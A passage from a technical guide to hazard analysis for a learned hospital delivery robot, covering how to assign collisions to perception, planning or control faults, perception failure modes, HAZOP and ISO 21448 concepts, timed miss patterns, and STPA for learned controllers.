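3. Did the robot's body do what the robot had chosen?

A "no" to the first question means a perception fault, a "no" to the second means a planning fault, and a "no" to the third means a control fault. The analyst should answer all three even after a "no", because more than one part may have failed.

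The rule judges each part of the robot on the information it received. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) proposes an early version of this idea, which is to check whether software ever deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes separate analyses for errors in a robot's model of the world and for decisions that would be undesirable even if that model were perfect. The second analysis also covers the robot's movements, but a hazard table should separate movements from decisions because worn brakes and an unsafe policy need different repairs.

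Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, tried a similar rule on a simulated Toyota service robot. One automatic check compared what the robot perceived with the ground truth, a second compared its planned path with the objects it perceived, a third compared its motion with the planned path, and a fourth detected collisions. When the researchers sabotaged the planner, the robot hit a desk. The planning check failed before the collision check, while the perception and control checks passed. This result comes from a single planted fault in a simulator, where the ground truth was readily available.

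The experiment also shows why "accurate enough" needs a numerical definition. Yamaguchi and colleagues accepted a perception error as long as it fell below 10 cm at least once in any five seconds. Their robot's top speed is 0.22 m/s, so it travels at most 1.1 m in that time. The delivery robot would travel 6 m, five times its stopping distance. Tolerances for distance also vary. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) counts a vehicle as detected if the software places its centre within 2 m of its true position. A 2 m error may be reasonable for a lorry, but in a hospital corridor it could put a person on the wrong side of a wall.

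### Why belief stays out of the hazardous scenario

Hawkins and colleagues use the robot's belief to generate the combinations, but they leave it out of the hazardous scenario because it is only a hypothesised cause. The two collisions in the grid therefore become one scenario. A wrong belief may contribute to an accident, but the robot's decision determines whether the outcome is safe.

The main practical benefit comes when the software changes. If the manufacturer replaces the person detector, the scenario, the harm and any test that sends a dummy out from behind a trolley still apply. The team has to revisit only the rows whose causes involve the detector, and look for causes that the new one adds. A scenario that mentioned the detector would also make little sense for a robot without a separate detector.

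Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, make a similar separation for automated driving. They define dangerous patterns of perception errors for a task, such as detecting oncoming vehicles, without reference to the component that performs it. Replacing the detector changes how often these patterns occur but not the structure of the safety argument.

### When a correct detection comes too late

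The grid treats belief as a yes or no, but in the corridor the timing of the belief also matters. Suppose the robot is moving at its full speed of 1.2 m/s when a person steps out 1.5 m ahead. It needs 1.2 m to stop, including the distance it travels during the 0.4 s that detection and reaction normally take. That leaves 0.3 m to spare, which the robot covers in a quarter of a second at full speed.

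The detector reports ten times a second, and each missed report lets the robot travel another 12 cm before it reacts. Missing two in a row is harmless here, but missing three causes a collision. For this reason, Salay and colleagues define dangerous errors as patterns over time. One of their examples is missing objects within 20 m in at least 30% of a drive's frames.

If the person steps out only 1 m ahead, even a detector working normally cannot prevent the collision, so the analyst has to look further back. A good way is to find the last moment when the robot still had a safe option, then examine its estimate of the scene and the action it chose. If the person was half visible at that moment and the detector missed them, it is a perception fault. If the trolley hid them completely, no detector could have found them, and it is a planning fault because the robot chose to pass the trolley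 at full speed.

In *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (2023), a plan is valid only if the vehicle can carry it out. By that standard, ordering the delivery robot to stop within 0.5 m from full speed is a planning fault, because braking alone takes 0.72 m even when the brakes work as specified. A control fault occurs when the robot fails to make a stop that was achievable with the braking the designers specified. The robot that slides into the nurse on the mopped floor has a control fault, even if the best remedy is to approach the desk more slowly.

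### Wrong predictions about people

Sources differ on where prediction belongs. A diagram of a self-driving car in the SACE guidance includes it in perception, while *ROCAS* (2024), a method for analysing simulated driving accidents, treats it as a separate category. In one of the *ROCAS* accidents, the software had another car's speed right at 0.98 m/s, but its prediction was wrong because that speed was just under the 0.99 m/s threshold for treating an obstacle as still.

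The simplest way to classify a wrong prediction in a hazard table is to follow the robot's design. If one component outputs a prediction and another uses it, the prediction is part of the robot's belief, and a wrong one is a perception fault. The delivery robot has no separate prediction component. Its detector reports where people are, and any expectation about where they will go is inside the navigation policy. So when the robot pulls out of the lift in front of a slow-moving patient whom it has located correctly, the table records a planning fault and lists the wrong expectation as the cause.

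People also do unpredictable things, so a prediction can be reasonable and still turn out wrong. For example, a visitor walking straight down the corridor may turn back to ask a question. The fault is in planning if the predictor gave this a low probability and the planner did not allow for it, but in perception if the predictor treated it as impossible.

### Uncertainty that the planner ignores

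Suppose a detector gives a 40% probability that the half-hidden shape behind the trolley is a person. If that probability reaches the policy and the policy treats it as zero, the fault is in planning. If a filter discards every detection below 50%, the probability never reaches the policy, and the fault is in perception. The delivery robot's detector passes only positions to the policy, so the second case applies.

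A fault is harder to classify when the person is completely out of sight. The robot may be right that it sees nobody, but that doesn't mean nobody is there. A robot that assumes it does will never choose an action it believes is unsafe, so it would pass the 2013 check even while driving into areas it can't see. Its belief about whether someone is there needs a third value, "unknown".

Training can encourage this mistake. *Patronus* (2026), a driving system tested in simulation, gives its planner the exact positions of everyone nearby, including pedestrians hidden behind parked trucks. The paper acknowledges that the resulting scores are an upper bound and that safety margins chosen this way may be too tight for real sensors. If the delivery robot's policy was trained in such a simulator, an empty list of people always meant an empty corridor, so training gave it no reason to slow down beside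 a trolley.

Osborne and colleagues treat hidden areas partly as a perception problem. They require their robots to detect temporary blind corners, such as one created by a bag beside a desk. A depth camera could do this by detecting that its view is shorter than usual. If a robot has a component for detecting blind corners and that component misses one, the robot has a perception fault. The delivery robot has no such component, but its policy receives a laser outline of the trolley and could have learned to slow down. The table therefore records a planning fault, although the remedy may be to add a sensor.

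### Two small faults that harm only together

Suppose again that a person steps out 1.5 m ahead of the robot. This time the detector is 0.2 s late, and worn brakes slow the robot at 0.8 m/s² instead of 1 m/s². All figures are illustrative.

| Detection | Braking | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 m/s² | 1.20 m | Stops 30 cm short of the person |
| 0.2 s late | 1 m/s² | 1.44 m | Stops 6 cm short |
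| Normal | 0.8 m/s² | 1.38 m | Stops 12 cm short |
| 0.2 s late | 0.8 m/s² | 1.62 m | Hits the person at about 0.4 m/s |

Neither fault causes the collision by itself, and repairing either would prevent it. Analyzing one component at a time will miss this. Salay and colleagues, for instance, assume in their perception argument that every other component works as designed.

Several modules often make errors before the same collision, at least in simulation. In *MoDitector*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran two existing test generators on a self-driving system and checked its perception, prediction, planning and control separately. They could not trace 47 of the 98 collisions from one generator, or 190 of the 265 from the other, to a single module, typically because several had made errors before the crash.

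Those figures probably overstate how often faults combine, because an error found in the log may not have contributed to the failure. When Wang and colleagues added moderate errors to one module's output in runs that had gone well, the car failed in only 6% to 17% of cases on average, depending on the module.

A better test is to consider what would have happened without the fault. *Causality Analysis for Concurrent Reactive Systems (Extended Abstract)* (2019) distinguishes two versions of this test. The first is whether correct behaviour by certain components would have prevented the harm, and the second is whether their faults would have caused it even if everything else had worked. In the example, each fault passes the first test because repairing either the detector or the brakes would have prevented the harm. Only the two faults together pass the second, because neither would have caused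 the harm alone.

An analyst can try this on a recorded accident. *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (2015) describes a method by Gössler and colleagues that replaces a component's output with correct output from the moment the component went wrong, and checks whether the violation disappears. For the delivery robot, the analyst could insert the person's true position into the detector's output and rerun the policy. *Programs as Actual Causes* (2015) points out a weakness in this approach, which is that a log contains only the interactions that took place. If the robot had braked earlier, the person might have stepped back, but the log would not show that.

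*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) suggests that such reconstructions suit roughly the first second after a change, because people take about that long to react. The delivery robot takes 1.6 s to stop from full speed, so the end of any reconstructed stop is partly guesswork.

### Recording rows with several causes

After these tests, the team gives each cause that could produce the harm by itself its own row. If the harm needs two faults together, the team puts both in one row marked "combined" and notes how much of the safety margin each uses up. If the evidence fits several causes, the team keeps a row for each and marks them unconfirmed.

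A wrong action does not count as a second fault if it was reasonable given the incorrect perception output. For example, a policy that keeps its speed because its input omits a person has not failed in this sense, even though a more cautious policy might have slowed down anyway. The team can still add that caution as a countermeasure.

The table below applies the rule to a collision with a person who steps out from behind the trolley.

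| Cause | Type of fault | What the logs would show |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses someone whom the trolley half hides | Perception | A person in the camera images but not in the detector's output |
| The policy passes at full speed a trolley that completely hides someone | Planning | Nobody in the images; the trolley in the laser scan; a chosen speed of 1.2 m/s |
| The policy keeps its speed although the detector has found the person | Planning | The person in the policy's input; a chosen speed of 1.2 m/s |
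| The brakes do not respond | Control | A chosen speed of zero while the wheels keep turning |
| The detector is 0.2 s late and the brakes are worn | Combined: perception and control | A late first detection, and weaker braking than specified |

Someone can be hurt even when the answer to all three questions is "yes". For example, a visitor walking backwards might fall over a robot that has correctly stopped. *AgentMoT* (2026) sorts its self-driving system's failures by type and separates events that originate in the surroundings from the system's own errors. A hazard table should do the same, but the team should still consider a countermeasure, such as a light or sound that might have warned the visitor.

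### The logs needed to assign a fault

An ordinary record of the robot's position and speed shows that it hit somebody, but not which of these causes was responsible. To tell them apart, the robot has to save what passes between its parts: the camera images and laser scans, the detector's output, everything the policy receives, the speed and direction the policy chooses, the commands to the motors and brakes, and the wheels' actual movement. It should also save the detections it discards as too uncertain, and the version of each network.

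The log should also record the robot's estimates of its own state. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (2025), which examines bugs between components of robot software, found 16 that gave robots wrong information about the world or themselves. Seven concerned the robot's own state, such as its position or joint angles. If the delivery robot's position estimate is off by half a metre, it can detect everyone correctly and still misjudge which side of the corridor is free.

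All these records need a common clock. At full speed, a timing error of a tenth of a second misplaces the robot in the record by 12 cm, twice the margin between the late detection and a collision in the example above.

The true state of the surroundings is the hardest information to obtain. A simulator supplies it automatically, but in a hospital somebody has to reconstruct it afterwards, usually from the robot's own images. Those images cannot show a person whom the trolley hid completely. A fixed camera in the corridor or a witness may provide the missing information. Without either, the team should leave the cause unconfirmed.

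## Listing the failures of learned perception

A team that reads "perception fault" in the type column knows which part of the robot to look at, but not how that part failed. The cause column should give the failure mode, because a detector that never finds a patient needs a different remedy from one that finds the patient half a second late.

Recent robot studies differ on how many failures start in perception. *Socially-Aware Autonomous Doorway Traversal and Payload Delivery for Emergency Assistance* (2026) describes a robot that drives through doorways to bring people what they need in an emergency. Perception was its main source of failures, and in two of the test scenarios every failure came from a detection error. In *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026), "perception-error motion" accounts for only 13 of 126 recorded events involving humanoid robots and people. But that list mixes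 causes with outcomes, and some of the 18 events listed separately as "fall onto human" may also have begun with a perception error.

### Eight failure modes

The examples below are illustrative.

| Failure mode | What the delivery robot's detector does | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | Reports nobody where a patient is standing | The robot keeps its speed |
| Phantom | Reports a person where there is a life-size poster of a nurse | The robot brakes hard and a porter behind walks into it |
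| Misclassified | Takes a patient sitting on the floor for a laundry bag | The robot passes 20 cm away instead of 1 m |
| Misplaced | Puts a visitor 1 m further away than they are | The robot brakes too late |
| Partly seen | Finds a patient in a wheelchair but not their outstretched leg | The robot clips the foot |
| Intermittent | Finds a cleaner in some images and loses them in others | The robot slows down and speeds up again |
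| Late | First reports a child 0.3 s after they come into view | The robot travels 36 cm further before it reacts |
| Wrong but credible | Reports a visitor's reflection in a glass door as the visitor | The robot steers away from the reflection and towards the visitor |

These failure modes overlap. The delivery robot's detector recognises only people, so mistaking a patient for a laundry bag amounts to missing them. A detector with more categories can also fail because it has no category for what is in front of it. The doorway robot classified doors as open or closed and struggled with half-open ones. Its designers suggest estimating the door's angle instead.

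"Wrong but credible" describes how hard an error is to catch. If the detector places a person inside a wall, a simple check against the map can reject the report, but a reflection at a plausible distance passes such checks. Many detectors attach a confidence score to each object, but evidence suggests that low scores are an unreliable way to find these errors. In *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026), the lowest confidence score in each decision cycle explained about 9% of the variation in the system's own risk score, while the distance to the nearest obstacle explained about 37%. A safety margin proportional to confidence would have been smallest for the closest and most safety-critical class of object. Confidence scores also cannot reveal a person the detector misses, because only detected objects get a score.

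To find these failures systematically, Hawkins and colleagues give the standard guide words new meanings for perception. "More" means the robot detects several objects when there is one, and "less" means it detects fewer than there are. "As well as" means it wrongly treats an extra area as navigable, "part of" means it detects an object incompletely, and "other than" means it classifies an object as something else. They also suggest adding "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible". They recommend HAZOP while the design is still abstract, and FMEA once engineers have chosen the sensors and know their limits.

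### A HAZOP for camera-based perception

Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities*, worked out a fuller version for cars. They start with hazards already found by analysing the whole vehicle, then look for perception errors that could cause them. They examine the handover from perception to decision-making, because the decision-making software has nothing to check its picture of the world against. If that picture differs significantly from reality, the car is in what they call a hazardous internal system state. The definition requires a significant difference because every such picture lags a little and has limited precision.

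Molloy and McDermid started from the original HAZOP guide words instead of SHARD's five, which are implicitly meant for simple data such as single numbers. They dropped "before" and "after", since the order in which the software identifies objects doesn't matter here, and added "intermittent". That left ten: "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "other than", "reverse", "early", "late" and "intermittent". The first five all describe missing or phantom objects, and Molloy and McDermid accept that experience may show they can be merged.

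Their examples come from real systems. One car mistook the moon for an amber traffic light, which is an "other than" deviation and could make the car slow down when drivers behind it see no reason to. Another displayed a cloud formation as a crossing truck. They consider this error unlikely to be hazardous because the false truck disappears as the car moves on. Analysts therefore have to check a deviation against the situation before counting it as a cause of harm.

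The main example is a lane-keeping system that uses a camera to keep the car in the centre of the lane. It needs six kinds of information: the drivable area, the lane markings, the car's position in the lane, its orientation, the current curvature of the road and the curvature ahead. Combining these with the guide words gave 26 deviations, each with consequences for motorways, other main roads and towns. Here are three, shortened, with their consequences for main roads other than motorways.

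| Information | Guide word | Deviation | Hazard | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivable area | As well as | The car also recognises an area beside the road as drivable | It may drive there | It enters the verge, a bus lane or a cycle lane |
| Lane markings | Less | The car recognises fewer markings than there are | It may follow a path outside its lane | It crosses into oncoming traffic |
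| Curvature ahead | Less | The car predicts a gentler bend than the real one | It does not slow down enough | It crosses into oncoming traffic or leaves the road |

These 26 rows describe consequences clearly but causes poorly. All of them list "Incorrect interpretation of camera data" as a cause, which gives the people who train the network nothing to act on. None uses "late", although lateness is one of the failures that motivated the method. The rows for automatic emergency braking also wrongly list braking too early as the result of overestimating the distance to the car ahead, when the car would brake too late. The rows for cruise control treat the same deviation correctly.

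Molloy and McDermid present the tables to show that the method is feasible, and do not count the hazards that it found and other methods missed. They answer the objection that competent designers would catch these problems anyway by pointing out that such malfunctions keep turning up in cars on the road. One requirement they derive is to reject physically impossible readings, which is worth writing down even if it seems obvious. They mention a medical device that caused two deaths partly because it did not respond to impossible values.

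They also list unfinished work. The tables need a column for operating mode, because the same error matters more at speed than when pulling away. The tables also treat each sensor separately, although sensors can fail together. At the time of publication, they were trying the method on a small delivery robot in a university building. There is little evidence of its use since then. The guidance that Hawkins and colleagues, including McDermid, revised in July 2026 puts its perception guide words in a short note and leaves fuller examples to planned case studies. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) takes a different approach for cars, using a workflow that analyses accidental hazards and deliberate attacks on the perception network together.

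### When nothing is broken

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, has a better vocabulary for causes. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, explain how it complements ISO 26262, which covers vehicles that depart from their specified behaviour. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, which are inadequate specifications or components that do not perform well enough. A triggering condition is the combination of circumstances that activates an insufficiency. These concepts fit hospital robots well, although neither standard was written for them.

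Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a driverless shuttle that uses cameras to judge its distance from the footpath. The cameras work poorly when the sun is strong and low, so the shuttle may drive too close to pedestrians even though no camera has failed. Similar causes in the hospital might look like these illustrative examples.

| | Low sun | Unusual posture |
|---|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | The detector performs poorly in glare | The detector performs poorly on people who are not upright |
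| Triggering condition | The sun shines through the window at the end of the ward | A patient bends down to pick up a slipper |
| Hazardous behaviour | The robot keeps its speed | The robot keeps its speed |
| What turns it into harm | A visitor is in the robot's path | The patient is in the robot's path |

The cause column should list both the insufficiency and the trigger, because the developers have to repair the insufficiency and the testers have to reproduce the trigger. Sometimes the hospital can remove the trigger, for instance by putting a blind on the window.

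An inadequate specification can cause harm even when the detector's output is correct. Gupta (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components (Research Summary)*, describes an example from Smith, Denney and Pai in which some lane markings are missing, so a self-driving car aligns itself accurately with other markings and ends up in the wrong lane. The delivery robot's equivalent would be a detector that outputs the exact position of a patient's head and shoulders when the policy needs the position of the feet.

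Triggers can be hard to identify. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that a network may miss an object because of what surrounds it, or because of image noise that nobody can describe in words. Proving the cause would take two images that differ only in that respect, which may be impossible to produce. They argue that safety does not require this proof. A team can instead divide the expected conditions into groups, by posture and lighting for example, and measure the error rate in each. It is also sensible for a hazard table to name the trigger where the team knows it, and otherwise the group of conditions with the high error rate.

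A component's official rating can keep it out of this analysis. Conventional analysis labels parts that need no special safety measures "QM", for quality management. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) warns that engineers often take this label to mean that a part also has no functional insufficiencies, and so exclude AI components from rigorous evaluation. A team could make this mistake with the delivery robot by reasoning that the bumper is the safety device and the detector only makes the ride smoother.

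### Tracing a miss back to the training data

If the detector misses half-hidden people, the next step is to find out why it learned to miss them. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) applies guide words at three levels: the whole system, the development of the learned component, and the inside of the network. Its example is an underwater robot that finds its dock with a camera and a neural network. The rows below are shortened.

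| Level | Part examined | Deviation | Result | Cause | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Data from the camera to the classifier | No action | Erratic path | The sensor briefly sends no data | Acoustic guidance as a second source |
| Development | Labelling | Wrong label | Low accuracy | People make mistakes when labelling | Sanity checks on the labels |
| Inside the network | Feature extraction | Wrong extraction | Lost image information | Unsuitable settings in one type of layer | A different type of that layer |

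At the development level, "less" and "more" refer to amounts of data, and "part of" refers to an incomplete definition or setting. Qi and colleagues add the terms "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (an attacker has altered the data) and "incapable" (nobody can label the data properly). They call problems at the two lower levels latent hazards, because a bad label can cause harm only when a robot acts on what the network learned from it.

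Connecting the levels is difficult. Qi and colleagues suggest looking for matching guide words, so an analyst who sees "no localisation" at one level would consider a link with "no action" at another. They concede that this works only if the analysts happened to choose the same words. They also sketch a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes with a probability for each link, but its probabilities are made up for illustration. A chain from a labelling mistake to a collision is therefore a hypothesis that the team still has to test.

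For the delivery robot, the test could start with the labelling instructions. Suppose the rule was to skip anyone less than half visible, to keep the labels tidy. The annotators followed it perfectly, and the network learned to treat mostly hidden people as background. To confirm this, the developers can relabel those images, retrain the network and see whether it misses fewer of these people.

A second method treats development as a production process. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) applies process FMEA, which manufacturers use to find weak steps in a production line, to eleven development steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback after release. It lists potential failures for each step and known good practices against them. The team is describing its own method. Most of its members work at Torc, which develops self-driving vehicles, and one is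 from the testing company TÜV Rheinland. Here are four of the steps, with illustrative failures for the delivery robot.

| Step | What could go wrong | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Collect data requests | The request does not mention people behind trolleys | Have nurses and porters review the request |
| Collect data | The crew films at night, when the corridors are empty | Set quotas for times of day and for half-hidden people |
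| Validate model | The test images come from the same recordings as the training images | Collect a separate test set on another ward |
| Analyse model feedback | The hospital buys taller trolleys and nobody notices more misses | Monitor the detector's performance in service |

Schmitt and colleagues say the template can address "many if not all" of the activities that the main standards for autonomous vehicles require or recommend, but they leave a proof of concept to future work. Some of its pairings of cause and remedy are odd. For poorly designed input features, it suggests documenting the transformations, which would help someone find the problem later but would not fix it. It also has no separate step for labelling, where the illustrative fault above arose. The template is useful as a checklist of places to look, but a team should still check that each remedy fits its cause.

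### Sequences of errors

Missing an object in a single image rarely leads to harm. Czarnecki and Kuwajima object that ISO 21448 gives engineers no way to specify which errors over time are dangerous, and their model, STEAM, provides one. Its main concept is the hazardous error pattern, which describes how large errors must be and how they must be spread over time to cause hazardous behaviour. For example, a detector might miss an obstacle for more than a certain total time during one approach.

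STEAM also separates conditions by what they affect. An obstacle's colour changes the camera image but not the force of a collision, while a slippery road lengthens the stopping distance but may leave the image unchanged. The obstacle's presence affects both the image and the physical outcome. Testers of the delivery robot can therefore vary the colour of patients' gowns in recorded images, but to test the effect of a wet floor they need the actual robot or a good simulation of it.

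The companion method, MoSAFE, derives the patterns by working backwards from the vehicle's behaviour. In the main example, a car travelling at 15 m/s approaches a stationary car and should brake gently and stop 5 m behind it.

1. The analyst describes the hazardous behaviour, here an interruption in braking, and uses a simple physical model to find how much of it the car can tolerate. Interruptions that add up to less than 1.97 s cannot cause a crash, however they are spread over the approach.
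2. The analyst works out which inputs would make the driving policy stop braking. It stops whenever the tracker, which follows objects from one image to the next, reports that the road is clear.
3. The analyst does the same for the tracker. It keeps an object "alive" through a short gap in detections, so it can hide some of the detector's misses but never adds any. At ten images a second, fewer than 19 misses in the 150 images of the approach are therefore safe.
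4. The derivation ends at the detector, because nobody can reason backwards through a large neural network to the images that defeat it. Testers have to measure how often the dangerous pattern occurs.

At each step, the analyst looks for the weakest precondition, which is the broadest set of inputs that would produce the dangerous output. When that set is too complicated to work out exactly, MoSAFE uses a larger set that is sure to contain it. The result is cautious because it counts some harmless sequences as dangerous.

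Czarnecki and Kuwajima compared this reasoning with real driving software in a detailed simulator. Once adjusted to that car, the model predicted that 16 consecutive misses would be safe, nine of them because of the tracker. In the simulator, 23 misses caused no collisions in 100 runs, 24 caused collisions in 17% of runs, and 27 caused a collision in every run. The prediction was conservative, mainly because the model assumed that the car would accelerate as hard as it could whenever it lost sight of the obstacle. The comparison covers only one type of approach and only unbroken runs of misses, which are the worst case in the model.

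The sharp rise between 23 and 27 misses shows why the number of consecutive misses matters so much. The delivery robot's limit is far lower, at two misses when a hidden person steps out 1.5 m ahead. A tracker would not help here, because it can only keep tracking a person the detector has already found.

### Why the average miss rate misleads

Suppose, for illustration, that the detector misses a visible person in 10% of images. The chance of three misses in a row depends on how the misses are related.

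| How misses are related | Chance of three in a row | Average length of a run of misses |
|---|---|---|
| Each image is independent | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% | 1.1 images |
| After a miss, the next image has an 80% chance of a miss | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 6.4% | 5 images |
| The detector misses one person in ten every time and everyone else never | 10% | The whole encounter |

An ordinary test on separate images would give all three detectors the same score. The second detector's average miss rate stays at 10% if a miss follows a successful detection 2.2% of the time. If people step out 1.5 m ahead of the robot 100 times a year and nothing else stops it, the first detector leads to a collision about once in ten years and the second about six times a year.

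Independence is the least plausible of the three assumptions. Images a tenth of a second apart show the same person in almost the same posture and light, so if the detector misses the person in one, it will probably miss them in the next. The 80% is invented, and a team has to measure its own figure from continuous recordings. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) gives each new measurement a probability of detecting an unsafe area, and lets the safety margin grow as measurements accumulate. Any calculation of this kind needs the same caution, because ten nearly identical images contain much less information than ten independent ones.

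Assuming that images are independent also changes which improvement looks best. Halving the miss rate to 5% makes three misses in a row one-eighth as likely under that assumption, but only halves the probability, to 3.2%, if each miss still makes the next one 80% likely. Keeping the miss rate at 10% and cutting the chance of a repeated miss from 80% to 50% lowers the probability more, to 2.5%. A second sensor that fails for different reasons can break up long runs of misses in this way. Hawkins and colleagues likewise propose a sensor of another type for a robot that may miss translucent walls.

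The chance, per encounter, that the robot notices a person too late to act is a more useful figure than the miss rate per image. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) models this probability for a robot that treats strawberry plants with ultraviolet light, which can injure people. It models a person approaching from the side while the robot is moving between rows, because an earlier FMEA had found the greatest risk in that situation.

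### The trolley row, revised

In the trolley row, the person is half visible while the robot approaches. If they come into partial view 3.9 m away and step out when the robot is 1.5 m away, the detector has two seconds, or about 20 images, to find them. If it misses them in 10% of images and the misses are independent, the chance of missing all 20 is one in 10²⁰, and a team could strike the row from the table as impossible. With the 80% figure, the chance is about one in 700. If the detector never recognises people whom a trolley hides from the waist down, it will miss such a person in all 20 images every time.

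The cause "the person detector misses someone half hidden behind the trolley" is too vague because it covers both lasting and short misses. The team should list these as separate causes.

| Failure mode | Cause | Evidence to collect | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | The detector misses a half-hidden person throughout the approach because the training labels left such people out | The share of recorded approaches in which it never finds the person | Relabel and retrain; let the laser scanner trigger the brakes |
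| Late | The detector misses a person in the first three images after they step out 1.5 m ahead | The lengths of runs of misses in continuous recordings | Cap the speed at 0.5 m/s beside trolleys |

The speed cap helps much more with the second cause than with the first. At 0.5 m/s the robot needs only about 0.33 m to stop and moves 5 cm between images, so it can miss the person in 23 images in a row, instead of two, and still stop in time. With the 80% figure, the chance of a longer run of misses is about 0.06%, down from 6.4% for three misses at full speed. But if the detector cannot recognise the person at all, more images don't help, and preventing the collision depends on the laser scanner.

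## Listing the failures of learned planning and control

Even a perfect person detector would not prevent every collision in the ward corridor. If a trolley completely hides someone, the outcome depends on the navigation policy's speed command and how well the wheels and brakes carry it out. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) suits planning and control because it analyses commands.

### The four steps of STPA

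In the first step, the analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazards, which in STPA are states of the whole system that could lead to those losses. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and leaving out the word "unsafe", because "the robot is in an unsafe state" does not tell anyone what to prevent. Two hazards are enough for the delivery robot here:

- H1: The robot is closer to a person in its path than its stopping distance.
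- H2: The robot blocks a route that staff need in an emergency.

Turning a hazard round gives a constraint. From H1, the robot must stay at least its stopping distance away from anyone in its path.

In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram that places each controller above whatever it controls, with commands going down and feedback coming up. Each controller has a control algorithm, which selects its commands, and a process model, which represents the state of whatever it controls. On the delivery robot, a pharmacist sets the destination, the policy chooses a speed and direction, and the motor controller turns these into commands to the wheels and brakes. The detector, the laser scanner and the wheel sensors supply the feedback. The bumper and the red stop button have their own arrows because they bypass the policy.

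The third step is to find the unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

1. The controller does not give it when the situation requires it.
2. The controller gives it when it should not, or gives too much or too little of it.
3. The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The command ends too soon or lasts too long.

Leveson and Thomas call these four categories provably complete, but analysts still have to think of the situations that fall under them. Each entry names the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the hazard it leads to. The context matters most, since nobody would build in a command that is always unsafe. It has to describe the true situation, even if the robot's estimate of it is wrong. An entry stays on the list even when there is a safeguard, such as the bumper, because analysts assume the worst case, in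 which the safeguard may also fail.

The fourth step is to explain how each unsafe control action could come about, and how a safe command could fail to take effect.

### Unsafe commands on the delivery robot

The policy outputs only a speed and a direction, so the team first has to define each command in those terms. For example, "slow" could mean any chosen speed up to 0.5 m/s, "stop" a speed of zero, and "change path" a direction that takes the robot at least 30 cm off its previous line.

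| How the command is unsafe | Slow | Stop | Change path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The robot passes a trolley that could hide a person (H1) | A patient is standing in the path with no room to pass (H1) | Porters are pushing a bed towards the robot on the same side (H1) |
| Given | A resuscitation team is hurrying along behind the robot (H2) | The robot is in the lift doorway during an emergency (H2) | A patient is walking on the side the robot steers towards (H1) |
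| Too early, too late or out of order | The robot slows only when a visitor is already within its stopping distance (H1) | The command comes 0.8 m from a patient, at 1.2 m/s (H1) | The robot swings out from behind a bed before it has slowed down (H1) |
| Ended too soon or lasted too long | The robot speeds up beside the second of two trolleys (H1) | The robot moves off while a patient is still crossing (H1) | The robot keeps steering away from a visitor until it reaches a patient by the far wall (H1) |

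Several of these entries resemble the deviations produced by SHARD's guide words. The patient crossing in front of the lift appeared under "early" in SHARD and appears here as a stop that ended too soon. STPA adds more at the next step, where the analyst traces the control loop to look for causes.

### From an unsafe command to its causes

The table below does this for a robot that passes a trolley at full speed while someone is behind it.

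| Place in the loop | Scenario | Type of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | The detector misses someone half behind the trolley | Perception |
| Process model | The robot's position estimate is wrong, so the policy's input shows the trolley as part of a wall | Perception |
| Control algorithm | The policy has learned to pass trolleys at full speed | Planning |
| Another controller | The hospital's dispatch software marks the delivery as urgent and lifts the speed cap | Planning |
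| Control path | The policy chooses 0.5 m/s, but the message reaches the motor controller late | Control |
| Controlled process | The brakes respond, but the wheels slide on a wet floor | Control |

In the last two rows, the policy gave the right command. An analyst who stopped after the third step would have missed both.

Leveson and Thomas warn against listing single factors such as "wheel speed sensor failure" at this point, because that turns the exercise back into FMEA. Such a list would miss one of their own scenarios, in which no part fails. An aircraft lands with its automatic brakes armed, and the anti-skid system releases and reapplies the brakes to keep the wheels turning. The measured wheel speed momentarily reaches zero, so the brake controller treats the aircraft as stopped and does not brake.

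Writing scenarios is also the step where beginners get stuck. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a fixed structure for scenarios, partly so that reviewers can see what is missing.

### What changes when the controller is learned

The statement "the policy has learned to pass trolleys at full speed" describes the problem but doesn't explain it, because a trained policy has no written rules to read.

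*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveys 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned parts. Seventeen modified the method. Only two modelled how developers built the system as well as how it operated, and none analysed the inside of the learned component. The paper proposes an extension, DeepSTPA, that does both. It treats developers as controllers. Their commands include the training scenarios, the network's settings and the reward function (the score that training is meant to maximise), and their feedback is test results. DeepSTPA also divides the network into layers and analyses what each one passes on.

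DeepSTPA was applied to an automatic emergency brake trained by trial and error. Ordinary STPA can identify that the brake component "does not provide the correct action signal". DeepSTPA adds possible reasons, such as an incomplete reward function or a layer whose settings make it discard too much information.

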